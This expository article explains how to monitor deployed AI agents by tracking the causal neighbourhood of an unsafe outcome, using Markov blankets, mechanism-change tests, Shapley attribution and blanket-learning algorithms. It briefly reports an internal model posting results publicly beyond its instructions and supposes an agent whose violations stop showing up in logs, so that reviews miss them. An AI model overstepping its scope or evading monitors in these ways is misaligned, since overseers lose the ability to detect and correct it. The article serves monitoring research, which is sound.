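# Local Causal Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems and the Problem of Hidden Confounders

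## Causal graphs, Markov blankets and the monitoring problem

Local causal monitoring is a way of monitoring an AI system in use by tracking only the few logged variables that are causally close to an unsafe outcome. It combines tools from causal inference (the study of how to tell causes from mere associations), machine learning model monitoring, and fault diagnosis in cloud software, where engineers trace a failure through many connected services. A deployment here means one AI system in use in one setting, with its own users, permissions and logs. A single developer's model may run in thousands of deployments.

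### What a monitor takes in and puts out

In *Monitoring AI systems*, Onnes (2022) gave an early description of a monitoring system as one that compares an AI system's inputs and outputs with expectations set by people and flags whatever fails to meet them. Onnes distinguished this from anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal data. The distinction matters because an unusual action may be proper, and an agent that oversteps its permissions every day soon stops looking unusual.

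Current monitors for AI agents (models with tools that let them run code, send messages or change files) read much more than inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage system. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short unit of text that a model produces at each step, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. These use more computing power and examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The system then produces an alert, and for a likely breach of a critical security boundary it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI applies this system to its own training runs and evaluations with tools and to all tool use by its Astra model, but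 the account does not cover customers' deployments in general.

The runtime monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) has a simpler design. It adds each event to a record of the agent's actions and checks that record against a list of safety rules. When the agent breaks a rule, the monitor pauses it, rolls back its work or escalates the case to someone else.

Monitoring everything takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. Monitoring everything also makes real changes harder to detect without raising many false alarms. Suppose an operator logs 200 variables in each of 1,000 deployments and tests each variable for a change once a day. If each test has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm, the 200,000 tests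 produce about 200 false alarms a day. Monitoring four variables per deployment would produce about four. The operator could also get down to four while monitoring all 200 variables by requiring stronger evidence for each alarm, but would then miss more real changes. With a normally distributed test statistic, a shift of four standard errors in one variable triggers an alarm 82% of the time under the original threshold and 46% of the time under the stricter one. The benefit of monitoring only four variables depends on choosing the right four.

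Sometimes no single party has all the variables. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from thousands of customers. Anthropic's own model, Claude, rated 80% of the calls as coming from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. But Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, and it would not have seen a human review that took place later in a customer's own system. A model's developer may therefore lack facts about safeguards that a customer has on file. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and describes validated monitoring methods as nascent. Its list of unsolved problems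 includes detecting drift and keeping logs across distributed infrastructure.

A limited literature search up to October 2026 found no trial on deployed AI systems of a complete local causal monitor, from choosing the variables to raising the alarm. The rule checker in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* runs on live agents' event records but uses no causal graph. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a probabilistic monitor that uses a system's behaviour to infer hidden risk states for its datasets, hardware and models. This monitor does not select variables by their causal closeness to an outcome, and Banerjee and Raju support it with theorems and an illustrative example. Evidence for the parts of local causal monitoring therefore has to come from other kinds of system.

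### A running example

Consider an AI agent that many companies use for office work such as updating customer records. Each record in the data covers one session of work and holds seven variables, each with two values:

- T, the target: the agent acts outside its authorised scope.
- A: a human approval step is on.
- W: the agent has write permission, so that it can change files and records.
- C: the company has a compliance rule on approval.
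- D: the customer's plan, basic or full.
- L: an anomaly appears in the activity log.
- N: a network fault occurs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an outcome like T, in which an internal model told to post its results only to the company's Slack also posted them to a public code repository.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and without cycles. For the example it is:

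C → A → T ← W ← D, and T → L ← N

A variable's direct causes are its parents, and its direct effects are its children. The parents of T are A and W, and its only child is L. N is a co-parent of T because both are parents of L.

The graph lets one write the joint distribution of all seven variables as a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(C, D, N, A, W, T, L) = P(C) · P(D) · P(N) · P(A | C) · P(W | D) · P(T | A, W) · P(L | T, N)

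Each factor is a mechanism, the probability distribution of a variable given its direct causes. An unrestricted distribution over seven binary variables takes 127 numbers to specify, while this product takes 15. One mechanism can also change without changing the others. If a company drops its compliance rule, approval becomes rarer, but P(T | A, W), the risk for given values of approval and permission, does not change.

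The following invented figures give that risk, in sessions per 1,000 in which the agent acts outside its scope:

| | Approval on | Approval off |
|---|---|---|
| No write permission | 1 | 4 |
| Write permission | 10 | 40 |

Half of all sessions have write permission and half fall under a compliance rule. Approval is on in 90% of sessions under the rule and in 10% of the others. A network fault occurs in 5% of sessions. An anomaly appears in the log in 1% of sessions with neither T nor N, 80% of those with only T, 50% of those with only N, and 90% of those with both.

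### How paths carry association

A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. Whether a path carries association depends on the variables between its endpoints and on which of them the analyst holds fixed, and three patterns cover every case.

In a chain such as C → A → T, the two ends are associated until one fixes the middle variable, which blocks the path. Sessions under the compliance rule (C) have a risk of about 7 per 1,000, compared with about 20 per 1,000 for other sessions. Among sessions with approval (A) on, the risk is 5.5 per 1,000 with or without the rule, because the rule affects T only through A.

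A fork has a common cause in the middle. The example's graph has no fork, but adding an arrow from W to A would create one. Suppose companies switch approval on mainly for agents that can write. Then the path A ← W → T links approval and overstepping, even if approval has no effect on overstepping. Holding W fixed blocks this path.

A collider behaves the opposite way. In T → L ← N, both arrows point into L, and the path is blocked unless L is fixed, so network faults are equally common whether or not the agent oversteps. Fixing L opens the path. For example, the risk of T is 4% in a session that has write permission and has approval off. If an anomaly appears in the log and the network has no fault, the probability of T rises to 77%. If the network does have a fault, the probability rises only to 7%, because the fault is enough to explain the anomaly. An engineer who studies only sessions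 with anomalies has unintentionally fixed L, and will find T and N negatively related in those sessions although neither affects the other. Fixing an effect of L, such as a support ticket triggered by the anomaly, also opens the path.

More generally, a set of fixed variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are d-separated and therefore independent given the set.

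### The Markov blanket

The rule determines which variables a monitor of T needs. The Markov blanket of T is the smallest set of recorded variables that, once their values are known, makes all other recorded variables uninformative about T. Judea Pearl introduced the term in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. He used "Markov blanket" for any set with this property and "Markov boundary" for the smallest one, but later work often uses "blanket" for the smallest. In a causal graph without hidden variables, and under the faithfulness assumption explained below, the blanket consists of the target's parents, children and co-parents, which for T are A, W, L and N.

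The factorisation shows why. To get the probability of T given everything else, one takes the product of the seven mechanisms and divides it by its sum over both values of T. Every factor that does not contain T appears above and below the line and cancels. Two factors remain:

P(T | A, W, L, N, C, D) = P(T | A, W) · P(L | T, N) ÷ Σ_t P(T = t | A, W) · P(L | T = t, N)

The estimate no longer includes C and D, although they are still causes of T and a company could lower its risk by adopting the rule. Once a monitor has the actual state of the approval step and the actual permissions, the rule and the plan add nothing to its estimate. The estimate now depends on 16 combinations of values, instead of the 64 that all six variables would give. With 200 logged variables instead of six, the reduction would be far larger, provided that the blanket stays small.

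The monitor needs all four variables. N is the least obvious because it has no association with T on its own, so an analyst who ranks variables by their correlation with T would discard it. Without N, the monitor would put the probability of T at 49% after any anomaly in a session with write permission and no approval. Adding N splits these sessions into one group where the probability is 77% and another where it is 7%.

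In practice, the operator does not know the graph in advance. The operator could try to learn all of it from data, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* that recovering a structure over every observed variable may be needlessly demanding, both computationally and statistically, when the question concerns one target. They narrow the search to the target's neighbourhood. They tested their method on simulated graphs, standard benchmark structures and gene expression data, but not on AI systems.

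### Observing a variable and setting it

The blanket is a tool for prediction, but a company deciding whether to require approval in every session wants to know what would happen to T if it changed A. Pearl's do-notation distinguishes prediction from intervention. P(T | A = on) is the risk among sessions in which approval happened to be on, whereas P(T | do(A = on)) is the risk if someone switched approval on in all sessions, regardless of what would otherwise have decided it. In the factorisation, do(A = on) replaces the mechanism P(A | C) with the chosen value and leaves the other six mechanisms unchanged.

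The log, L, is in the blanket because it is good evidence about T, but setting L does not change the probability of T. In a session with write permission, no approval and a sound network, observing no anomaly lowers that probability from 4% to 0.8%. If an engineer disables the anomaly detector, so that L is always "no anomaly", the probability stays at 4%.

In the original graph, the two quantities are equal for approval because A and T are linked only by A's effect on T. The risk is 5.5 per 1,000 with approval on and 22 per 1,000 with it off, whether one observes A or sets it. The two quantities differ when A and T share a cause, which is called a confounder of the relation between them.

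Suppose again that W affects A, with approval on in 90% of sessions with write permission and 10% of those without. In the table, approval reduces risk fourfold at either level of permission. But the overall risk is now 9.1 per 1,000 sessions with approval and 7.6 without, because most approved sessions involve agents that can write. A naive comparison of these two rates would suggest that approval does harm.

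The remedy, when the common cause is on record, is to compare like with like and then average over the common cause as it occurs in all sessions:

P(T | do(A = a)) = Σ_w P(T | A = a, W = w) · P(W = w)

This is the adjustment formula for one recorded common cause. With approval on, it gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 10 = 5.5 per 1,000, and with approval off, ½ · 4 + ½ · 40 = 22, the same as before. The naive comparison is wrong because it weights the same risks by P(W | A), the mix of permissions within each approval group. The formula requires sessions with and without approval at each level of permission. If every agent that could write had approval on, there would be no data from which to estimate the figure of 40.

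Such confounding is a realistic worry. In Anthropic's sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude rated both complexity and involvement. If agents also overstep more often on complex tasks, then task complexity is a common cause of A and T, and it would make approval look more effective than it is. An operator who logs complexity can adjust for it in the same way as for W.

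### Two assumptions

The argument so far assumes causal sufficiency, which means that no two recorded variables share an unrecorded common cause, or hidden confounder. This assumption fails if, for instance, complexity affects both approval and overstepping but nobody logs it. Adjusting for the recorded variables can then still give a wrong answer.

Learning the blanket from data also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. This assumption can fail when two effects cancel. For example, companies that switch approval on may feel safe enough to grant write permission more freely. If the added risk from W offsets the risk that approval prevents, A and T will look unrelated in the logs.

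## How a monitor that watches a few variables raises an alarm

A local monitor can raise an alarm when the predicted risk of a single session is too high, when the target's mechanism has changed since an earlier period, or when two variables that should be independent according to the causal graph have become related. All three checks depend on a causal graph, which the operator has to draw from knowledge of the system or learn from its logs.

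### The predicted risk of one session

For each session, the monitor reads the values of A, W, L and N and computes P(T | A, W, L, N), the risk given the Markov blanket. It raises an alarm when this risk exceeds a threshold, which the operator can set from costs. If a review costs r, a missed violation costs m, and a review prevents the damage, a review is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds r ÷ m. For example, if a missed violation costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 10%.

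A case with rounder figures than the earlier ones shows how the variables work together. Fix approval and permission at a setting where the agent acts outside its scope in 2% of sessions, and let network faults occur independently in 10%. An anomaly appears in the log (L = 1) in 90% of sessions with a violation, a fault or both, and in 1% of the rest. The probability of a violation, a fault or both is 1 − 0.98 · 0.90 = 0.118, so Bayes' rule gives

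P(T | L = 1) = (0.02 · 0.9) ÷ (0.118 · 0.9 + 0.882 · 0.01) ≈ 0.16

The monitor can do better if it also reads N:

P(T | L = 1, N = 1) = (0.02 · 0.9) ÷ 0.9 = 0.02

P(T | L = 1, N = 0) = (0.02 · 0.9) ÷ (0.02 · 0.9 + 0.98 · 0.01) ≈ 0.65

As in the earlier example, a network fault is enough to explain the anomaly, here so completely that the risk stays at 2%.

Reading N greatly reduces the number of reviews. A monitor that ignores N gives every anomaly a 16% probability of being a violation, which is above the 10% threshold, so it sends 115 of every 1,000 sessions to review and finds 18 of the 20 violations. A monitor that reads N sends only 25 sessions to review and finds 16. Reviewing the other 90 would have found about two more violations, too few to justify the extra work.

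The 65% depends on the logger as well as the agent. Suppose a new version of the logger is more sensitive and reports an anomaly in 5% of ordinary sessions instead of 1%. The correct figure for an anomaly without a fault is now 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%, although the agent behaves as before. A monitor with the old figures still computes 65% and sends 60 sessions per 1,000 for review to find the same 16 violations. If the operator refits the monitor and uses a threshold of 50%, these sessions no longer raise alarms.

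P(T | A, W) stays at 2% throughout. The full blanket gives the best estimate of whether the agent overstepped in a particular session, but to find out whether the agent has become more likely to overstep, the operator needs to look at the probability of the target given its parents alone.

### A change in the target's mechanism

This test compares sessions from a reference period with recent sessions, and T, A and W are known for every session. For each of the four combinations of approval and permission, the monitor calculates the difference between the two periods in the share of sessions with a violation, divides it by its standard error and squares the result. It then adds the four squares. If the mechanism has not changed, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom and exceeds 18.5 in about one in 1,000 tests.

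In the running example, the risk with write permission and no approval was 40 per 1,000. Suppose the reference period has 200 violations in 5,000 such sessions, and the recent period, after a model update, has 300 in 5,000. The difference is 4.6 standard errors, which adds 21 to the sum and is enough to raise an alarm by itself. Rarer violations are much harder to monitor. With approval on and no write permission, the risk is 1 per 1,000, so 5,000 sessions contain about five violations. An increase to ten would be a difference of only 1.3 standard errors. With counts this small, an exact test is also safer than the chi-squared approximation.

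The overall rate of violations is simpler to compare, but it can change because of the agent or because of how companies use it. If the share of sessions with write permission grows from 50% to 80%, the overall rate rises from 13.75 to 20.5 per 1,000 with no change in P(T | A, W). The operator then has no reason to suspect the agent, but should ask why permissions have widened.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, gave a general form of this test, adapted from earlier work on learning causal graphs. They pool the data from both periods and add a variable that marks each record's period. A variable's mechanism has changed if the variable still depends on the period marker once its parents are held fixed. They check for this dependence with a kernel-based conditional independence test, which does not assume any particular shape for the relation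 between the variables, at a significance level of 0.05. That level suits a single comparison, but an operator who ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year for each mechanism, compared with about one every three years at 0.001.

The test must also condition on the right parents of T. If the operator leaves out W and tests P(T | A), the spread of write permission will look like a change in the agent. An unrecorded cause of T can produce the same false alarm.

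### A broken independence

The graph implies other independences that a monitor can test without a reference period. In the running example, A and W are independent because the only path between them runs through T, a collider. C is independent of T given A and W, and L is independent of A and W given T and N.

The monitor needs only the recent settings of A and W to test the first of these. Suppose that approval is on in 550 of 1,000 recent sessions with write permission and in 450 of 1,000 without. The difference is 4.5 standard errors, and its square is 20. This exceeds 10.8, the threshold for a single square at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, so the monitor raises an alarm. When an independence holds only given other variables, the monitor groups sessions by the values of those variables, repeats the comparison within each group and adds the squares, as in the mechanism test.

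The meaning of the alarm depends on which independence has failed. A link between A and W may mean that companies have started to choose approval according to permission, as in the earlier example of confounding. It is not evidence that the agent has become more dangerous. The predicted risk of each session remains correct because both variables are already in the blanket, but the operator now has to adjust for W when estimating the effect of approval. A link between C and T within groups that share the same A and W is more serious for the monitor. It means that a parent is missing or that an unrecorded cause affects both, so the predicted risk will be wrong for some companies.

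Both this test and the mechanism test, as calculated here, treat sessions as independent. That assumption is doubtful when a company sets approval once for all its agents, because 2,000 sessions from 20 companies then contain only about 20 separate decisions about approval. An operator can allow for this by resampling whole companies to estimate the standard error. With little data, the tests miss most real changes, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing changed.

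### Tracing a change to its source

More than one mechanism may change at once. Suppose write permission spreads from 50% to 80% of sessions, and the risk with write permission and no approval rises from 40 to 60 per 1,000. The overall rate of violations rises from 13.75 to 28.5 per 1,000, but how much of the increase is attributed to each change depends on the order of the calculation. If the calculation changes the permissions first, they account for 6.75 of the increase and the agent for 8. If it changes the agent first, the permissions account for 9.75 and the agent for 5.

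Budhathoki and colleagues remove this dependence on order with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Each mechanism's share is its average contribution over all possible orders. In this example, permissions contribute 8.25 per 1,000 and the agent 6.5, which add up to the whole increase of 14.75. An exact calculation covers every combination of old and new mechanisms, so each added mechanism doubles the number of combinations. Only the mechanisms of T and its ancestors affect the rate of T, so the running example has five mechanisms and 32 combinations.

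C and D are among those ancestors, but neither is in the blanket. A monitor that records only the blanket can show that permissions have spread, but it cannot trace the spread to a change in customers' plans. The calculation does not use L and N, although they are in the blanket.

Estimates from two samples always differ a little, so a naive calculation would attribute some of the shift to mechanisms that have not changed. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore test each mechanism first and assign a contribution of zero if the test detects no change. They checked the attribution in simulations where the target was the sum of one to four independent inputs and the graph was given. With 500 records and a linear model, which was the correct type, the errors in the contributions summed to 0.29 on average for shifts of between 1 and 5. Gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible model, had larger errors,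 which grew with the size of the shift.

Their example with real data compares men and women, instead of two periods, in 30,718 US census records from 1994. It attributes almost all of the difference in income to the mechanism that determines occupation given education. This result cannot be checked against a known right answer, and it can be only as detailed as the records, which include people's level of education but not the subject they studied. Budhathoki and colleagues consider the subject important. They also do not establish how much a wrong graph would distort the results.

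The monitor's own risk model can fail too, as it did when the logger changed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the Shapley value to divide a drop in a model's performance among the mechanisms that may have changed. The method estimates how the model would perform if only some mechanisms had changed, by reweighting the old data to resemble the new data in those mechanisms. A mechanism that has not changed gets no share of the drop, so in the logger example the method should attribute the whole drop to P(L | T, N). The method assumes that the graph is known, that every variable is observed, and that mechanisms shift independently. It also assumes that anything that occurs now could have occurred in the reference period, so it would fail on a kind of permission that did not exist then.

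Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from the US Midwest and applied it to patients from the South, after removing some older patients from the training data to create a known shift. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older patients back to the training data, the gap in performance between the regions shrank by 36.6%. These results are encouraging, but they are only a partial check because the researchers did not know how much of the decline age should explain.

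Both methods require a graph, but *iSCAN* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2023) finds the changed mechanisms without learning a full one. It assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that each variable is a nonlinear function of its parents plus independent noise, typically Gaussian. Under these assumptions, if a variable has no children, the second derivative of the log density with respect to that variable is the same at every data point. If this remains true after pooling the datasets, the variable's mechanism is the same in all of them. The algorithm finds a childless variable, checks whether its mechanism has changed, removes the variable and repeats. With real data the second derivative is never exactly constant, so the algorithm divides its variance in the pooled data by the smallest variance in any single dataset, and reports a change if the ratio exceeds 2.

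Chen and colleagues simulated graphs of 10 to 50 variables, drew 500 records from each of two environments, and changed the mechanisms of a fifth of the variables between them. iSCAN identified the changed variables more accurately than all the methods they compared it with, including the test by Budhathoki and colleagues. But the simulated data had the additive form that iSCAN assumes. On gene data from ovarian cancer, where the true changes are unknown, iSCAN identified two genes that an earlier method had also found.

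iSCAN fits the running example poorly. It needs continuous variables, such as the length of a session, while approval and permission are either on or off. It is also less local than it first appears, because it has to remove every variable downstream of T before it can test T. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of records, so going from 1,000 records to 100,000 would take a million times as long.

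### Causal system maps

An engineer who knows which mechanism changed still has to find out what to repair. To help with this, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose a layered causal graph in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*. The top layer shows only the final output of each subsystem, such as a data pipeline or a served model. The second layer shows the steps inside each subsystem. It also includes "modulators", which are settings and states, such as a software version or a failed job, that affect how a step turns its input into output. The third layer represents the outside world.

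After an alert, an engineer works through the layers in order, using a method such as Shapley attribution to find where the change is concentrated. In the running example, the top layer might have arrows from permissions to the agent's actions and from the actions to the log. If anomalies have risen while permissions and actions are stable, the engineer looks inside the logging subsystem, finds that the logger's version has changed, and ends the search. If the change entered with the raw input data and nothing inside the pipeline explains it, the engineer looks for outside causes, such as a seasonal change in what customers ask for.

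The procedure also returns "cannot determine" when the change is concentrated on an outside variable itself and none of that variable's recorded causes explains it. An internal fault may have gone undetected, or a hidden confounder may have caused the change. This outcome is a useful addition to the Shapley method, which always divides the whole change among the recorded mechanisms, even when the real cause is unrecorded.

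Leest and colleagues illustrate the maps with a system that offers promotions to customers who may leave, but they report no experiments. The maps require each decision to be traceable back through every step that produced it. Existing tools mostly trace whole tables or columns, and Leest and colleagues regard tracing individual records as an open problem.

### Risk as a hidden state

CENTRY, the monitor by Banerjee and Raju that infers hidden risk states, instead predicts at each step what the AI system will receive and do next. It then computes a "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what happened. An operator can set a threshold on surprise to decide what to investigate. Banerjee and Raju warn that surprise does not measure risk, because an interaction can be unexpected but harmless, or harmful but entirely expected.

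CENTRY instead bases its decisions to intervene on three ratings between 0 and 1, one each for the risk from the system's datasets, hardware and models. It updates the ratings after every interaction and compares each with a budget. It can then restrict a component, for example by switching to a safer model. It does not need data on whether harm occurred at each step, although past cases whose cause has been investigated can help train it.

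In exchange, CENTRY relies on its three hidden states leaving distinguishable traces in behaviour. Banerjee and Raju prove that it can identify the source of a problem under this condition, but acknowledge that the condition can fail when data, hardware and models have similar effects. One of their results gives a sample size for the simplest case, with one-dimensional states and a single affected component. If the component's shift is as large as the noise in one observation, about 40 independent observations are enough to choose between two possible sources with 95% confidence. They add that successive interactions are often not independent, in which case more observations would be needed.

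In the logger example, the causal graph treats logging as a separate mechanism, P(L | T, N), which the operator can test directly provided that T is known for enough sessions. CENTRY's three components don't include logging, so a change in the logger would tend to show up as a risk from one of them unless the operator added a fourth, which the framework allows.

### When the outcome is known late or never

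That condition is often hard to meet, because someone has to establish whether the agent really acted outside its scope, which may take weeks or never happen. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring before a model's predictions reach users, when no true outcomes exist yet, from monitoring afterwards, when an operator can often collect them. Mougan Navarro writes that without true outcomes, measures such as accuracy are extremely hard and often impossible to estimate. He proposes watching for changes in how much each input contributes to the model's predictions, which can reveal that the model is handling new data differently. But these contributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they stay the same if P(T | A, W) changes while A and W do not.

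Without records of T, an operator may be unable to tell a noisier logger from an agent that commits more violations. In the simplified case, the new logger raised the share of fault-free sessions with an anomaly from 2.8% to 6.7%. With the old logger, the same rise would occur if the agent's violation rate went from 2% to 6.4%. Sessions with a fault do not help distinguish the two explanations, because they show an anomaly 90% of the time in either case. At this setting of approval and permission, no number of records of A, W, L and N could distinguish them. The operator would have to establish T for some sessions, or feed the logger sessions whose contents are already known.

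Recent sessions look safer than they were because investigators have not yet found all the violations in them. If investigators find only half of all violations within a week, a true rise from 40 to 60 per 1,000 will at first look like a fall to 30. The operator can avoid this by counting, for both periods, only the violations that investigators found within a week of each session.

A more lasting error arises if staff investigate only sessions with an anomaly. In the simplified case, 16% of those sessions contain a violation under the old logger and 12% under the new one, so the agent seems to have improved when only the logger has changed. Staff can correct for this by also reviewing a random sample of the other sessions. If they review 5% of them, each violation found there counts as 20. These estimates are noisy, because about 200 violations in 100,000 sessions leave no anomaly, and a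 5% sample would find about ten of them.

Automated labels are cheaper. Banerjee and Raju cite prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines synthetic labels with a small set of true labels to calculate a lower bound on the current risk. The method limits the chance of a false alarm, even with a finite sample.

### When the system adapts

A monitor also changes the system it watches. Leest and colleagues describe how a company's decision about which customers to contact determines which customers are in the data for its next model. Similarly, suppose staff respond to each alarm by turning on approval for later sessions at the company where it occurred. Approval then becomes concentrated in companies whose agents have already overstepped, perhaps because their tasks are unusually difficult. The rate of violations among approved sessions rises, and the mechanism test raises an alarm although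 no agent has changed. If the operator logs each alarm and the response to it, the monitor can at least treat past alarms as a cause of A.

The agent may also change, either because developers retrain it on sessions that the monitor has passed or because its users learn which requests lead to a review. Suppose that, in sessions without a network fault, violations now leave an anomaly in the log only 30% of the time instead of 90%. In the simplified case, the number of fault-free sessions with an anomaly falls from 25 to 14 per 1,000, which looks like an improvement. The agent still oversteps in 20 sessions per 1,000, but reviews of the sessions above the threshold now find only five of these violations instead of 16. The mechanism test correctly gives no alarm, because P(T | A, W) is still 2%. P(L | T, N) has changed, so the operator also has to test the log's mechanism, using values of T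 from randomly chosen sessions.

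## Learning the Markov blanket and its causal directions from logs

An operator without a causal graph can try to learn the part around the target from logs. The standard methods assume causal sufficiency (no hidden confounders), and the examples below satisfy that assumption. Learning the graph is still hard when violations are rare.

### Growing and shrinking a set of candidates

A simple approach is to collect every variable that seems related to the target and then discard those that the others make redundant. Margaritis and Thrun, in *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods*, turned this idea into the Grow-Shrink algorithm:

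1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Grow: if a variable outside S is associated with T given S, add it to S. Repeat until there is no such variable.
3. Shrink: if a variable in S is independent of T given the rest of S, remove it. Repeat until there is no such variable.
4. Return S as the Markov blanket.

In the running example, suppose that every test is correct and that the algorithm takes the variables in the order C, D, N, A, W, L. It adds C, because sessions under the compliance rule have a lower risk, and D, because the customer's plan affects permissions. It skips N, which has no association with T at this point, and then adds A, W and L. On the second pass, the set contains L, and a network fault is informative about T given L, so the algorithm adds N.

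All six variables are now in S. The shrinking phase removes C and D, because A and W make them redundant, and leaves the correct blanket of A, W, L and N. The search takes 13 tests, seven to grow the set and six to shrink it. Margaritis and Thrun show that the number of tests for one target grows only in proportion to the number of recorded variables.

C and D entered the set only because they came before the variables that make them redundant. A later algorithm, IAMB (Incremental Association Markov Blanket), avoids this by re-ranking the remaining variables after each addition and adding the one most strongly associated with T given the current set. With the example's figures, IAMB adds L first and N second, because N becomes highly informative once L is fixed. It then adds W and A. C and D never enter, so there is nothing to remove.

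IAMB calculates 24 associations here instead of 13, but it holds at most four variables fixed at once, while Grow-Shrink holds up to five. According to *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021), IAMB and a variant that alternates between growing and shrinking handled simulated networks of up to 1,000 variables and found blankets more accurately than Grow-Shrink.

### Holding fewer variables fixed

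A test that holds k binary variables fixed splits the data into 2^k groups. For discrete data, the number of records that Grow-Shrink and IAMB need therefore grows exponentially with the size of the blanket (*Learning LWF Chain Graphs*, 2020).

The algorithms MMMB (Min-Max Markov Blanket) and HITON-MB need less data. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) describes how they look for the parents and children of the target T before its co-parents. A parent or child stays associated with T whichever other variables one conditions on, so the algorithms can drop a variable as soon as they find any small set that makes it independent of T.

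In the running example, the algorithms immediately rule out N as a neighbour of T because the two are independent with nothing fixed. They rule out C when A is fixed, and D when W is fixed, which leaves A, W and L. They then search around each of these three in the same way and find C next to A, D next to W, and N next to L. A neighbour of a neighbour is a co-parent if it becomes associated with T when the variable between them is fixed. This is true of N, but not of C or D. No test in the example needs more than two fixed variables.

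The disadvantage is that HITON can need many tests. *A survey on independence-based Markov networks learning* (2011) explains that HITON may try every subset of its current candidates as the fixed set. If T has six neighbours among 200 variables, HITON may run up to 64 tests per variable, or 12,800 for T alone, followed by a similar search around each neighbour. In practice, most variables drop out after a few tests.

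Total conditioning, by contrast, tests each variable's association with the target once, holding all the other variables fixed. In *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, Pellet and Elisseeff (2008) rely on the fact that, under faithfulness, a variable belongs to the blanket exactly when it is associated with the target given all the other variables. With 200 binary variables, splitting the records into groups by the values of the variables held fixed is unworkable, because almost every group would be empty. Pellet and Elisseeff designed the method for normally distributed data, where a partial correlation can hold many variables fixed without splitting the records.

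| Method | Tests for one target among n other variables | Most variables fixed at once in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grow-Shrink | proportional to n | 5 |
| IAMB | up to n for each variable added | 4 |
| MMMB, HITON-MB | up to n · 2^k with k neighbours, then a search around each neighbour | 2 |
| Total conditioning | n | 5 |

These methods also work in some systems with feedback. Suppose each record covers a company's whole week instead of one session. Within the same record, approval then affects violations, and violations lead staff to switch on approval. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) proves that a correct blanket algorithm still finds the blanket in such a system, under a version of faithfulness adapted to cycles. Its experiments on simulated data used total conditioning for graphs of up to 50 variables and Fast-IAMB,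 a faster variant of IAMB, for graphs of 100 and 250.

### Giving the arrows a direction

The operator also has to know which members of the blanket are parents of T to run the mechanism test. If the operator mistook L for a parent, they would test P(T | A, W, L), and an increase in the logger's sensitivity would look like a change in the agent.

The algorithm gets its first causal directions from colliders. Suppose two variables are both neighbours of a third but not of each other. If they are independent when the third is not fixed but associated when it is, both arrows must point into the third. In the running example, A and W meet this condition with T as the third variable, and T and N meet it with L. The algorithm can draw A → T ← W and T → L ← N, which gives the direction of every arrow at the target.

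Propagation uses known arrows to orient others. If the operator had not logged N, the collider at L would be missing, but A → T would still determine the direction between T and L. The reverse arrow, L → T, would make T a collider between A and L, so A and L would be independent until one fixed T. But A and L are associated, and fixing T removes the association, so the arrow must run from T to L. A second propagation rule rejects any direction that would create a cycle.

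Sometimes the evidence needed to direct an arrow lies outside the blanket. Suppose approval depends on both the compliance rule and write permission, which adds an arrow from W to A. A and W are now neighbours, so T no longer shows the collider pattern. An algorithm that uses only T and its blanket cannot direct the arrows between A, W and T. If it also tests the relationships around A, the tests show that C and W are independent but become dependent when one conditions on A, which gives C → A ← W. Since C affects T only through approval, and A is not a collider between C and T, the arrow between A and T must be A → T. W → T then follows, because T → W would close a cycle.

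Li and colleagues describe a family of algorithms that expand the search in this way. PCD-by-PCD starts with a set containing the target's parents, children and some other descendants. It then finds the same kind of set for each newly discovered neighbour, identifying colliders and propagating arrow directions. MB-by-MB does the same with whole Markov blankets and is more efficient. CMB (Causal Markov Blanket) checks how independences among the target's neighbours change when the target is fixed, and moves outwards if the directions of some of the target's arrows remain undecided. All three can stop once they have determined the direction of every arrow connected to the target, without learning the rest of the graph.

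The direction of some arrows can't be determined even with unlimited data, because different graphs can imply the same independences. In the original example, the arrow between C and A could point either way, because C → A → T and C ← A → T both imply that C and T are associated but become independent given A.

The problem can also affect the target. If every agent has write permission and nobody logs network faults, the graph reduces to the chain C → A → T → L. Three other graphs without colliders imply the same independences, so independence tests cannot distinguish the four. One of them is the complete reversal, C ← A ← T ← L, in which the log entry causes the violation. An operator who knows that the log entry comes after the agent's action can rule out the reversal. An experiment, such as switching approval on at random, can also settle a direction.

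### Rare outcomes

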